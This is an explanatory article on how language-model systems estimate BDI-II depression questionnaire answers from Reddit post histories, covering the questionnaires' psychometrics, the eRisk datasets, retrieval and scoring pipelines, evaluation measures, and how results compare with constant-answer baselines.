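# How reliably language models fill in depression questionnaires from a person's text and explain the scores

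## The questionnaire and the task given to the model

Depression questionnaires are short standard forms on which people report their own symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest. The answers add up to a score for how severe the depression is. Since 2019, researchers have been building systems that fill in these forms from what a person has already written or said. Most of the recent systems use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives the person's text and a question from the form, and produces a score and often a short written reason for it.

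A system like this could estimate the severity of depression in people who have never filled in a questionnaire, and readers could use its reasons to check each score against the text. Both uses depend on the scores being right often enough. Judging whether they are requires some knowledge of the questionnaires and of the data researchers use to test the systems.

### The BDI-II and the PHQ-9

Most of this research uses the Beck Depression Inventory, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues first published in 1961. Beck, Steer and Brown published the second edition, the BDI-II, in 1996. They revised it to fit DSM-IV, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual at the time, which defined a major depressive episode as requiring symptoms lasting two weeks. They replaced four items, including weight loss and inability to work, with agitation, worthlessness, difficulty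 concentrating and loss of energy.

The BDI-II has 21 items. Each is a group of statements worth 0 to 3 points, and the person picks the one that best fits how they have felt "during the past two weeks, including today" (reproduced in UC Santa Cruz's *Beck’s Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II)*). For example, the options for energy are no loss of energy (0), somewhat less than before (1), too little to do much (2) and too little to do anything (3). If two statements fit equally well, the person picks the higher-scoring one. The sleep and appetite items have seven options because they cover both increases and decreases, but both directions earn the same points. The total ranges from 0 to 63.

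The manual divides that range into four bands: minimal (0–13), mild (14–19), moderate (20–28) and severe (29–63), as listed in *The utility of behavioral activation therapy in addressing emotional problems*, a case study that used the form. Many studies of language models use other bands: 0–9, 10–18, 19–29 and 30–63. These come from the eRisk competition, the source of the field's main test data, and are the cut-offs of the original inventory, as shown in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Beck Depression Inventory (BDI)*. The two schemes differ for totals of 10 to 13, 19 and 29. For example, a total of 12 is minimal by the manual and mild in eRisk.

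The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, is the other questionnaire that comes up often. Its nine items correspond to the nine DSM-IV symptoms of major depression, and the person marks how often each was present over the past two weeks, from not at all (0) to nearly every day (3). Totals run from 0 to 27. Researchers commonly treat 10 or more as clinically significant, as *Vulnerable conditions syndemic, depression, and suicidal ideation among school children in China* does. A PHQ-9 answer is roughly a count of days, while many BDI-II answers describe how much the person has changed from their usual state. This difference matters when scoring from text, though a single post about a sleepless night is weak evidence for either kind of answer.

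### Questionnaire, rating scale and diagnostic interview

The BDI-II and the PHQ-9 are self-report questionnaires. The person rates how bad each symptom is, and the ratings produce a severity score. Nobody checks whether the person understood the questions or whether another illness explains the symptoms.

On a clinician-rated scale, a trained assessor questions the person and then scores each symptom. Two widely used examples are the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, with 17 items in its original version, and the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), with ten. These also produce a severity score, but the assessor can follow up a vague answer, take account of slowed speech or a flat expression, and depart from the person's own account. Correlations between the BDI-II and other depression scales, including the Hamilton and the MADRS, range from 0.66 to 0.86, so even a model that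 reproduced someone's BDI-II answers exactly would predict a clinician's score imperfectly.

In a structured diagnostic interview, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), the interviewer decides whether a person has a disorder by asking set questions about each criterion. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, along with distress or impairment. The interviewer also has to rule out other causes, such as a drug or a physical illness. A high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis, because it can also result from one of those causes or from an anxiety disorder.

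Basker, Moses and colleagues (2007), in *The psychometric properties of Beck Depression Inventory for adolescent depression*, used all three kinds of instrument with 181 adolescents at schools in India. A paediatrician gave them a Tamil version of the original BDI. The researchers also used the Children's Depression Rating Scale, and an independent psychiatrist, whose diagnosis served as the standard, interviewed the adolescents. With a cut-off of 5 points, the BDI detected 90.9% of those the psychiatrist diagnosed as depressed, but it correctly ruled out depression in only 17.6% of the rest.

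Papers on language models sometimes blur these distinctions. Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, write that psychological questionnaires typically require trained professionals to administer them in person, and *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) contains a similar statement about the BDI-II. But people fill in the BDI-II themselves, and completing and scoring it takes five to ten minutes, according to *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors*. A shortage of clinicians is therefore a weak reason to automate the BDI-II, though it is a good reason to automate a Hamilton rating or a SCID. A better reason to automate the BDI-II is that nobody has asked the person to fill it in, or that the person would not do so.

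### How well the BDI-II performs when people fill it in

Anyone who offers a machine-filled BDI-II as a substitute should compare it with the record of the ordinary one. Part of that record concerns internal consistency, the degree to which answers to different items rise and fall together from person to person. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for a form with k items is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total).

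If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. Alpha approaches 1 as the items become more strongly correlated. The manual gives an alpha of 0.92 for 500 outpatients and 0.93 for 120 college students, and *The relationship between resilience, anxiety, and depression in Chinese collegiate athletes* repeats these figures.

Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the scores of the same people on two occasions. The manual gives 0.93, from 26 outpatients who filled in the form twice, a week apart. With so few people, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.85 and 0.97. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* summarises a meta-analysis of 99 studies and 31,413 people, which found an alpha of 0.89 and an average retest correlation of 0.75 over a median gap of six weeks.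 This correlation is probably lower than the manual's partly because depression can lift or deepen in six weeks.

A correlation also does not detect a shift that affects everyone's scores alike. In an experiment with 237 people from outside the clinic, who received no treatment, scores fell over time among those who filled in the BDI-II weekly, but not among those who filled it in monthly or every two months. On its own, a falling score on repeated forms is therefore weak evidence of recovery.

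Researchers measure a questionnaire's accuracy against a diagnosis by its sensitivity, the share of depressed people it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without depression it leaves unflagged. In pooled results from 27 studies, the best BDI-II cut-off was about 14.5 points, with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.78. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, the questionnaire would flag 86 of the depressed people and 198 of the other 900, so fewer than one in three of the people flagged would be depressed. The best cut-off depends on the setting. A cut-off of 13 or more works best in primary care and among healthy people, and 19 or more works best among psychiatric patients.

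Even these figures may overstate how well the questionnaire performs. Voss's thesis *Psychometric properties of most commonly used screening and case finding tools*, built on six published reviews, found that most validation studies of depression screening tools had samples too small for a precise estimate. They may also have selectively reported the cut-offs that happened to perform well.

### What the model receives and what it returns

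A large language model is a program that computes how likely each word or fragment of a word is to come next in a text. Its developers set the billions of numbers inside it by training it on a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. It produces an answer one fragment at a time. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. In this task, it typically contains an instruction to estimate how the person would answer, a questionnaire item with its options, some of the person's own text, and the format of the reply.

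Ravenda and colleagues write the task as a function, f(Text, Itemᵢ) → Sᵢ, which takes the person's text and questionnaire item i and returns a score Sᵢ. The 21 item scores add up to the total. Much earlier work predicted a label such as "depressed" directly from the text, which gave a reader little to examine. With a score for each item, the reader can at least see which symptoms make up the total.

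The prompt can ask the model for a score followed by a justification, or for step-by-step reasoning that ends in a score. In both cases, the model generates the reason the same way it generates the score, one word or part of a word at a time. This process doesn't guarantee that the reason describes how the model arrived at the score.

The texts given to the model differ mainly in whether anyone asked the person about symptoms. People write social media posts for other purposes and can post for years without mentioning their appetite. Some researchers instead ask people to write answers for the assessment, such as a paragraph on how they have been sleeping. In interviews, a clinician or researcher goes through the symptoms with the person, and the transcripts often come with ratings that can be compared with the model's.

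Another kind of text comes from chats with a machine, in which the program can ask its own follow-up questions. The recent eRisk chat tasks used simulated people. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) describes a pilot with twelve personas that the organisers created from real users' writings. Each team's system had to converse with every persona, estimate its BDI-II total and name up to four main symptoms. In 2026 the personas were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, adapted to imitate people with different depression profiles. Success in such a task means that one program has identified the depression profile another was imitating, which is different from assessing a patient.

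### The eRisk questionnaires of 2019 to 2021

eRisk, short for Early Risk Prediction on the Internet, has run every year since 2017 as part of CLEF, a European series of evaluation campaigns for search and language technology. The organisers release a collection of data, teams submit predictions, and the organisers score them all in the same way. The first depression tasks called for a decision on whether a Reddit user showed signs of depression. In 2019 the organisers added what *Overview of eRisk 2019. Early Risk Prediction on the Internet* presents as an "innovative challenge", the automatic filling-in of a depression questionnaire.

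Reddit users filled in the BDI-II and consented to the use of their posting histories (Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2025, *DepreSym*). The eRisk organisers extracted each history right after the person submitted the form (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021*). Teams received the full histories and returned 21 answers for each person, which the organisers compared with the person's own. In 2019 the teams had no completed questionnaires to train their systems on, but by 2021 they could use those of the 90 people from the two earlier rounds.

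The sizes of the three collections, as *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) gives them, were:

| Year | People | Posts | Average posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 10,418 | 521 |
| 2020 | 70 | 33,304 | 476 |
| 2021 | 80 | 31,125 | 389 |

The averages hide a wide spread. In 2019 the shortest history had 29 posts and the longest about 1,500.

The volunteers were also far from representative of the public. Ravenda and colleagues counted 8 of the 20 people in 2019 and 19 of the 70 in 2020 in the severe band. For 2021, Parapar and colleagues report a baseline that answers 0 to every item, so its error for each person equals that person's total. Its average error was 45% of the 63 possible points, which means the volunteers averaged about 28. The outpatients with mood disorders in the BDI-II manual averaged 26.6. The baseline also places everyone in the minimal band,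 which was correct for only 7.5% of the 2021 volunteers, or six of the 80. Testing a system on these people therefore shows little about whether it gives low scores to people who are well.

The questionnaire and the posts also cover different periods. The instructions that Parapar and colleagues print leave out the two-week window and tell people to pick the statement that describes how they feel. The histories, with hundreds of posts each, can reach much further back. A post about despair may accurately describe how its writer felt a year or two earlier without indicating how they answered the questionnaire.

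Even so, as Pérez and colleagues point out, the collections were the first to contain evidence on single symptoms that came directly from the people concerned. Earlier collections had only a label for the whole person. *Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation* (2022) describes the three sets as the benchmark for the task, and researchers were still using them in late 2026. Because every team works on the same people and the same forms, a new system's results are directly comparable with old ones.

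The questionnaire answers are linked to a person, not to particular posts. The data show that someone chose 2 for sadness, for example, but not which sentence, if any, indicates this. Pérez and colleagues later had three assessors judge 21,580 sentences from Reddit for their relevance to the BDI-II symptoms, which helps test whether a system can find evidence. But for the 170 people from 2019 to 2021, the organisers can only check whether a score is right, because they have no reference explanations to compare with a system's reasons.

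## How a model turns a user's posts into item scores

Most systems that fill in the BDI-II from a Reddit history follow the same steps. They split the history into posts or sentences and pick out the text most likely to be relevant to each of the 21 items. A language model then scores each item from that text, and the 21 scores add up to the total.

Researchers call the step of selecting posts retrieval, and they need it because the histories are long. The average volunteer in the 2019 collection wrote about 24,000 words, while the Llama 2 models in some early systems could process only about 3,000 at a time. Newer models accept far more, but Ravenda and colleagues still select posts first, partly because models reason less well over very long inputs.

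The systems differ mainly in what they pass to the model. The BDI-II item on tiredness or fatigue makes a good test case. Its options run from being no more tired than usual (0) to being too tired for most of the things one used to do (3). Suppose that a history of several hundred posts contains these four invented ones:

- "I'm exhausted by lunchtime. I've had to give up football and choir."
- "Tired again today. Slept ten hours and could still nap."
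- "My sister is so worn out since the baby came that she can barely get dressed."
- "The dishes have been in the sink since Sunday. I keep walking past them."

A careful reader would probably choose a score of 2 because of the football post, treat the nap post as milder support, ignore the post about the sister and hesitate over the one about the dishes.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most systems use embeddings to find relevant posts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network called an encoder computes the list and is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The ten encoders that Ravenda and colleagues tried produce lists of 384 to 1,024 numbers.

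The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is their cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

If each embedding had only two numbers, the fatigue item might be (0.8, 0.6), the nap post (0.6, 0.8) and a post about a bicycle repair (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the similarity of the item to the nap post is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Its similarity to the bicycle post is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so a retrieval system would rank the nap post higher.

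Cosine similarity detects a shared topic better than it detects whose symptom a post describes, or whether it describes a symptom at all. Aragón, Parapar and Losada (2024), in *Delving into the Depths*, give the example of a sentence about someone whose legs have turned to jelly after a day's hiking, which is relevant to tiredness but describes a pleasant day out. For the same reason, the post about the sister would probably rank high for fatigue. The post about the dishes would rank low because it never mentions being tired.

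### Passing on the five most similar posts

*Explainable Depression Detection Using Large Language Models on Social Media Data* (Wang, Inkpen and Buddhitha, 2024) describes one of the simplest complete pipelines. It discards any text that contains none of the chosen symptom keywords, ranks the rest by cosine similarity to a query for each item, and keeps the five most similar posts or comments. In a separate test of this search method on a large set of Reddit sentences, 60% of the ten top-ranked sentences for a symptom were relevant.

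In the fatigue example, the keyword filter would probably remove the dishes post. The other three would probably reach the model, along with two more posts to make up the five. Only the wording of the post about the sister shows that the exhaustion is hers.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the best post for each item. The model then gets all 21 posts whenever it scores an item, so a post the search found for the sleep item can affect the fatigue score.

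Wang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to imagine being a psychiatrist who prefers minor diagnoses to serious ones. The model must read the posts as a whole, give a number from 0 to 3 and explain why. The researchers added the psychiatrist because the models tended to exaggerate severity, whereas about 68% of the answers in the training data were 0 or 1. This instruction adapts the system to this group of volunteers and could push scores too low in a group with more severe symptoms.

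The prompt also leaves out the wording of the answer options. This saves space, and Wang and colleagues thought some options might confuse a model. On the crying item, for example, the highest score goes to people who feel like crying but can't. For fatigue, though, the omission removes useful information. Option 2 is officially worded as being too tired to do a lot of the things one used to do, which closely matches giving up football and choir, but the model has to infer what a 2 means without that wording.

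A short program then searches the model's reply for the number. If the reply contains no valid answer, Aragón and colleagues enter 0, which makes a formatting error look the same as the absence of a symptom. Researchers usually merge the seven options of the sleep and appetite items into four levels before comparing answers. Most then assign the total to one of eRisk's severity bands, but a few use the manual's bands.

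### Passing on a summary

A fixed limit of five posts can cut off relevant text when a person writes about a symptom often. Aragón and colleagues avoid this by summarising. They compare every sentence in the person's post history with the title and answer options of an item, and keep each sentence whose similarity to at least one of them exceeds 0.4. They then summarise these sentences with a version of BART, an older language model, that had received extra training on about 16,000 chat-style conversations with summaries.

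ChatGPT then receives the summary and the full answer options, and picks the option that fits best. It answers all the items for one user in a single chat, so its earlier answers stay in its context and may influence later ones. The summaries are short enough for a person to read. Aragón and colleagues gave them to a psychologist, who filled in the same questionnaires for comparison.

The weakness of this design is that the scoring model does not receive the original posts. If BART turned the football post and the sister post into "She is exhausted by lunchtime and can barely get dressed", nothing in ChatGPT's input would show that the sentence describes two people. A score of 3 would then be reasonable given the summary, even though the summary is false.

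### Letting the number of posts vary

Ravenda and colleagues' adaptive retrieval-augmented generation (aRAG) keeps the original posts but varies their number from item to item. It uses each of the four answer options as a separate query. For fatigue, the football post would match option 2 closely, and the nap post might match option 1.

For each query, an algorithm decides how many posts to keep based on how densely the posts' embeddings lie around the query. Roughly, it widens the neighbourhood around the query for as long as the density inside stays about the same, then keeps the posts it has reached. This assumes that posts within such a region have much the same meaning in relation to the query. On the 2019 data, the method retrieved between 9 and 20 posts per item on average, depending on the encoder. The language model then scores the item, either directly or after reasoning step by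 step. Small models generally did better when they answered directly.

Using the answer options as queries introduces errors of its own. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* describes a case where this kind of retrieval selected a message assuring somebody else that they were not worthless, because it resembled the option "I do not feel I am worthless". For agitation, it returned a post about the side effects of antidepressants. In the fatigue example, the post about the sister who can barely get dressed might be the best match for option 3, the most severe answer, even though it isn't about the user.

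AdaDepression, a 2026 system by Yangyang Xu and colleagues, searches in two hops. According to *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, it starts from examples in training users' data, then uses the symptom evidence it has found to guide the next selection. If the first hop found the football post, the second might find one about leaving a running club, even if that post never mentioned tiredness. But a mistake can spread in the same way. If the first hop wrongly selected the sister post, the second might find others about new parents. Unlike aRAG, the system also needs completed questionnaires from other people. It learns from them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to get a higher reward.

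### Writing a profile of the user first

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, argue that because the BDI-II is a self-report questionnaire, a system should try to predict how the particular person would describe themselves. Their system, UMer, therefore begins by writing a profile of the user.

One method divides a user's post history into chunks of 50 posts. A language model drafts a profile from the first chunk and revises it after each later chunk, which takes about ten rounds for an average history in the 2020 collection. The profile covers the person's habits of thought, behaviour, mood and style of expression. The prompt includes instructions not to retell events or make a diagnosis.

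UMer then searches the history with several queries for each item. A language model writes the queries from the item's description and from examples of how people express the symptom at each level of severity. Some examples come from collections such as DepreSym, the Reddit sentences that Pérez and colleagues assembled. The queries cover the symptom itself, everyday ways of expressing it, and related events and behaviour. A query about neglected chores could find the dishes post, which the other designs would probably miss. UMer merges the results, removes duplicates and keeps the 25 posts with the highest similarity.

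In the final step, the model separates direct evidence, which states the symptom, from indirect evidence, which only implies it. The football and nap posts would be direct evidence of fatigue, and the dishes post would be indirect evidence. No earlier step removes posts about other people, so the model would have to reject the sister post here. The model then chooses the answer the user would most likely give. The prompt includes an instruction not to infer symptoms from the profile alone.

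Xu and colleagues illustrate the profile's effect with one real user's score on the loss-of-pleasure item. The user wrote about sitting alone all day and about finding a story very funny. aRAG treated the humour as a sign of remaining enjoyment and gave a score of 1. According to UMer's profile, this user often joked to soften stress or embarrassment, and UMer gave a score of 2, which matched the user's own answer. The same reasoning would produce an error for someone who was simply amused, and one selected case can't show how often that happens.

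### Which of UMer's steps matter

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence in an ablation study, in which they removed one component at a time and rescored the 70 people in the 2020 collection. The table gives three measures. Exact agreement is the share of items on which the model gave the same answer as the person. Total-score closeness is 100% when the model's total equals the person's, and falls as the two move apart. Category agreement is the share of people whom the system placed in the right severity band.

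| Version of UMer | Exact agreement | Total-score closeness | Category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.0% | 84.1% | 40.0% |
| Without the profile | 38.6% | 81.7% | 28.6% |
| With standard retrieval in place of several queries | 40.3% | 82.6% | 31.4% |
| Without the separation of direct and indirect evidence | 39.1% | 81.7% | 38.6% |

Every removal made UMer's results worse, and removing the profile reduced exact agreement and category agreement the most. Without the profile, UMer got about 50 fewer of the 1,470 answers right and put eight fewer people in the correct category. Without the separation of evidence, it got about 42 fewer answers right but put only one fewer person in the correct category.

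These differences are less impressive given how much minor settings affect the results. When Xu and colleagues kept 30 posts per item instead of 25, exact agreement fell to 39.9%, and with 20 posts it fell to 39.2%. Both losses were larger than the one from dropping the multiple queries. A different encoder lowered exact agreement to 38.9% but raised category agreement to 44.3%, higher than the complete system's.

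Some of the apparent benefit of each component may therefore be due to chance or tuning. Xu and colleagues average their main results over three runs but give no margins of error. If they chose 25 posts because that number worked best on these 70 people, the complete version had an advantage over the reduced versions. The evidence is strongest for the profile, because removing it reduced exact agreement more than any of these setting changes did, though only slightly more than changing the encoder.

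### Extracting phrases instead of posts

The designs described so far have no separate step for checking whether a post is about its author, but SREE, the system in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, has two. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, first reads every post, without a prior similarity search, and copies out the shortest phrase that shows each symptom the user reports, along with a confidence from 0 to 1. Its instructions exclude other people's symptoms, advice, quotations and hypothetical remarks.

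A program then checks that each phrase occurs word for word in the post, ignoring differences in capital letters, quotation marks and spacing. It discards phrases that fail the check or have a confidence below 0.70. The check catches text the model made up, but a phrase that is in the post and describes someone other than the user would pass.

For fatigue, SREE would probably extract "I'm exhausted by lunchtime" and "Tired again today". It should extract nothing from the post about the sister, and it would probably also skip the one about the dishes. The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to read hundreds of posts one at a time before it scores anything.

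People often describe the same symptom many times, so SREE next selects a small set of representative phrases. If V is the set of all the phrases it found for an item, it looks for a subset S with a high value of

F(S) = Σ_{e ∈ V} max_{e′ ∈ S} R(e′) × sim(e, e′).

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two phrases, with negative values counted as 0. R is the relevance of a phrase, the average of its similarity to the item and its similarity to the closest answer option. For every phrase in V, the formula measures how well the best selected phrase represents it, which depends on being both similar to it and relevant to the item, and then adds up these values. A subset gets a high value if it represents everything the person wrote about the symptom, and a phrase that repeats an earlier one adds little.

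Suppose "I'm exhausted by lunchtime" has a relevance of 0.6, "Tired again today" has 0.5, and their similarity is 0.7. Choosing only the lunchtime phrase gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.02. Choosing only the other gives 0.85, so SREE takes the lunchtime phrase first. Adding the second phrase would raise the value to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10, a gain of 0.08. SREE stops when the next gain is less than a fifth of the first. That threshold is about 0.20 here, so it keeps only the lunchtime phrase. On the eRisk data, this procedure reduced the average number of phrases per item from seven or eight to fewer than two.

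The model receives each selected phrase with its full post. The full post matters for fatigue because football and choir, which point to a score of 2, don't appear in the lunchtime phrase. Under the scoring prompt, the model must also choose the highest level that the evidence "clearly and repeatedly" supports. This instruction is hard to apply after a selection step designed to remove repetition.

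Before scoring an item, the model decides whether the evidence shows the symptom in the user, answering absent, uncertain or present. If it answers absent, the item gets 0; otherwise the model chooses a score. This step is meant to catch extraction mistakes. In one case, the extraction step had listed a phrase about violent children at a clinic where the user worked as evidence of the user's own agitation. The prompt limits "absent" to clear cases because a wrong "absent" would give a real symptom a score of 0. When SREE has found no phrase for an item, its main version leaves the item unscored.

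*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* also compares how well four of the methods find evidence. The test used 441 posts by the 20 people from 2019, each containing a sentence that annotators had linked to a depression symptom.

| Method | Posts kept per person | Share of kept posts with labelled evidence | Share of labelled posts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of posts | 147 | 9% | 69% |
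| Adaptive retrieval (aRAG) | 123 | 10% | 65% |
| Two-hop retrieval | 143 | 10% | 73% |
| SREE's phrase extraction | 86 | 17% | 68% |

SREE's extraction step keeps far fewer irrelevant posts than the other methods and finds about as many of the relevant ones, but only about one in six of the posts it keeps contains labelled evidence. The true share is probably higher, because the annotators judged only sentences that an embedding search had picked out, and every other sentence counts as irrelevant. This selection should favour the methods that use embeddings, which makes SREE's lead more convincing.

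Finding a post that shows some symptom is easier than correctly identifying which symptom it shows. When Gemma-3-27B extracted phrases from 2,529 sentences with labels for particular symptoms, it found only 41% of the symptoms annotators marked as present.

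## How often the scores match the user's own answers

On eRisk's 2021 data, the best systems match the person's own answers on about 35 to 41% of items and place about half of the people in the right severity band. The baseline for judging any accuracy claim on these data is a system that answers 1 to every item without reading any text, which gets 32% of the items and 34% of the bands right.

### The four measures

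The eRisk organisers have used the same four measures since 2019, and later papers use them too. Let yᵢ be a person's answer to item i and ŷᵢ the system's answer, and let T and T̂ be the corresponding totals.

- Exact agreement is the share of the 21 items on which ŷᵢ = yᵢ. Its average over people is the average hit rate (AHR).
- Closeness gives partial credit. Each item earns (3 − |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|)/3, so a miss by one point earns two-thirds and a miss by three earns nothing. The average over items and people is the average closeness rate (ACR).
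- Total-score closeness is (63 − |T̂ − T|)/63. Averaged over people, it has the clumsy name "average difference between overall depression levels" (ADODL), although a higher value is better.
- Category agreement is the share of people for whom T̂ and T fall in the same severity band, or the depression category hit rate (DCHR).

In an invented example, a person answers 0 to six items, 1 to eight, 2 to five and 3 to two, for a total of 24. A model matches the person's answer on nine items, scores six one point too low and scores three one point too high. Of the other three, one is two points too low, one is three points too low and one is two points too high. The item errors add up to 16 points, but 11 of them are downward and 5 upward, so the model's total is only 6 points too low.

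| | Exact agreement | Closeness | Total | Total-score closeness | eRisk band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9/21 = 42.9% | 47/63 = 74.6% | 18 | 57/63 = 90.5% | Mild (wrong) |
| Always 1 | 8/21 = 38.1% | 48/63 = 76.2% | 21 | 60/63 = 95.2% | Moderate (right) |
| Always 0 | 6/21 = 28.6% | 39/63 = 61.9% | 0 | 39/63 = 61.9% | Minimal (wrong) |

The model gets more items exactly right than the constant answer of 1 does, and loses to it on everything else.

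Total-score closeness is never lower than the closeness of the individual answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. The two are equal for a system that always answers 0, because all its errors are in the same direction. A percentage that sounds high can also mean a large error. A total-score closeness of 80% means an average error of 12.6 points, enough to move someone from the middle of one severity band into the next.

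### Why answering 1 to everything does well

A system that always answers 1 is never wrong by more than 2 points on any item. It gives everybody a total of 21, which is moderate under both eRisk's bands and the manual's. Parapar and colleagues point out that the closeness measure favours such cautious answers.

Giving the same answer to every item works better for some groups than for others. In 2021, answering 1 every time exactly matched 32.02% of people's own answers, and answering 0 matched 23.03%. (The text of the eRisk overview swaps these two figures, but only the order in its results table fits the closeness scores.) The all-0 baseline's closeness of 54.92% implies an average answer of 1.35. Combined with the two percentages above, that means about 32% of the answers were 2s and 13% were 3s.

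The best single answer for closeness is 1, because it is the median of that distribution and the median has the smallest average distance from the values. Always answering 2 would have scored 31.6% on exact agreement and 69.5% on closeness.

For category agreement, though, answering 2 to every question would have worked better than answering 1. It gives a total of 42, which is in the severe band, as were 34 of the 80 people in 2021. That would have scored 42.5%, higher than any of the 36 runs that teams submitted that year. Only one of those runs beat the all-1 baseline on closeness, only two beat it on total-score closeness, and none beat it on all four measures.

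### Results on the 2021 data

The table sets the two baselines beside three of the strongest 2021 entries and a selection of later systems. All scores are percentages.

| System | People | Exact agreement | Closeness | Total-score closeness | Category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 80 | 32.02 | 72.90 | 81.63 | 33.75 |
| Always 0 | 80 | 23.03 | 54.92 | 54.92 | 7.50 |
| **2021 entries** | | | | | |
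| DUTH-ATHENA | 80 | 35.36 | 67.18 | 73.97 | 15.00 |
| UPV-Symanto | 80 | 34.17 | 73.17 | 82.42 | 32.50 |
| CYUT | 80 | 32.62 | 69.46 | 83.59 | 41.25 |
| **Wang and colleagues, 2024** | | | | | |
| Two models combined | 80 | 37.32 | 73.25 | 85.63 | 50.00 |
| Neural-chat-7B alone | 80 | 33.63 | 70.83 | 85.87 | 52.50 |
| **Xu and colleagues, October 2026** | | | | | |
| Adaptive retrieval, GPT-5.2 | 80 | – | 64.15 | 71.94 | 16.25 |
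| Adaptive retrieval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 29.56 | 64.23 | 71.15 | 18.75 |
| Adaptive retrieval, Kimi K2.5 | 80 | 28.38 | 63.27 | 68.90 | 20.00 |
| UMer, GPT-5.2 | 71 | 32.13 | 68.34 | 81.31 | 47.89 |
| UMer, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 32.60 | 68.41 | 84.01 | 52.11 |
| UMer, Kimi K2.5 | 69 | 35.21 | 72.44 | 82.72 | 44.93 |
| ***From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, November 2026, all with Gemma-3-27B** | | | | | |
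| Fixed number of posts | 79 | 34.30 | 72.27 | 85.09 | 55.70 |
| Adaptive retrieval | 79 | 33.76 | 70.81 | 82.62 | 51.90 |
| AdaDepression | 79 | 30.38 | 68.84 | 79.85 | 50.63 |
| Summaries | 79 | 23.33 | 55.98 | 65.14 | 12.66 |
| SREE, unscored items set to 0 | 79 | 30.74 | 65.38 | 76.91 | 20.25 |

Wang and colleagues combined two small open models, with each model answering the items it did better on in the training data. Their combination is the only system in the table that beats the constant answer of 1 on all four measures, and it leads by 0.35 points on closeness. Their headline results are 37.32, 73.25, 85.87 and 52.5, but these are the best figures from eight runs, and no single run achieved all four.

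Skaik and Inkpen reached the highest exact agreement on these data, 41.25%, in 2022. They used ten neural networks trained on completed questionnaires and assigned to different items. According to Wang and colleagues, the same system scored 83.79% on total-score closeness and 48.75% on category agreement. Later language models have placed more people in the right category but have not matched the system's exact agreement.

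The band results are also similar across models. *Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) tests a small Llama model with "steering", which shifts the numbers inside the model in a chosen direction while it runs. The steered model placed 39 of the 80 people in the correct band. Four other models, including Qwen 2.5 72B and Kimi K2, each placed between 37 and 43 correctly.

Some category scores are probably no better than a constant answer would get. Llama-2-13B, the weakest model Wang and colleagues tried, scored 42.5% in both runs, exactly what rating every user severe would score. Its totals were off by more than 17 points on average, so it may have rated nearly every user severe. The summary-based system's results with Gemma are close to those of always answering 0.

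Even a perfect reader of the posts would not score 100%, because people do not repeat their own answers exactly. The BDI-II manual reports a one-week retest correlation of 0.93. Assuming a standard deviation of 12 points, two totals from the same person would differ by about 3.6 points on average, which is a total-score closeness of 94%. Answering 1 to every question misses the user's total by an average of 11.6 points, and Wang and colleagues' best run misses by 8.9. Reading the posts therefore closes about a third of the gap between the constant answer and the 3.6-point retest difference.

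### Why adaptive retrieval fell below the constant answer

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues ran Ravenda and colleagues' adaptive retrieval method with three models far more capable than those Wang and colleagues used. The method did worse than answering 1 to every question. With Kimi K2.5, its total scores were off by an average of 19.6 points.

With GPT-5.2, nearly all the errors for a typical person must have run in the same direction. A closeness of 64.15% means that the item errors for each person added up to about 22.6 points, and the total was off by 17.7, so fewer than 5 points cancelled out. For UMer with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the item errors added up to about 19.9 points and the totals were off by only 10.1, so about half cancelled out.

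The scores were almost certainly too low. Xu and colleagues found that most models tended to give scores of 0 and 1, while the average total in the 2021 group was 28.4. A smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, gave more 1s and 2s, which put its scores at about the right level for this group. With the same retrieval method, it raised total-score closeness to 81.54% and category agreement to 35%, but its exact agreement on individual answers was hardly any higher, at 30.31%.

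A tendency to score low causes fewer errors in a group with milder symptoms. On the 2020 data, the same three models with adaptive retrieval exactly matched about 41% of the users' answers. About 35% of the answers in the 2019 and 2020 groups together were 0, compared with 23% in 2021. Part of the fall from 41% to below 30% is therefore due to differences between the groups, not to a change in how well the system reads.

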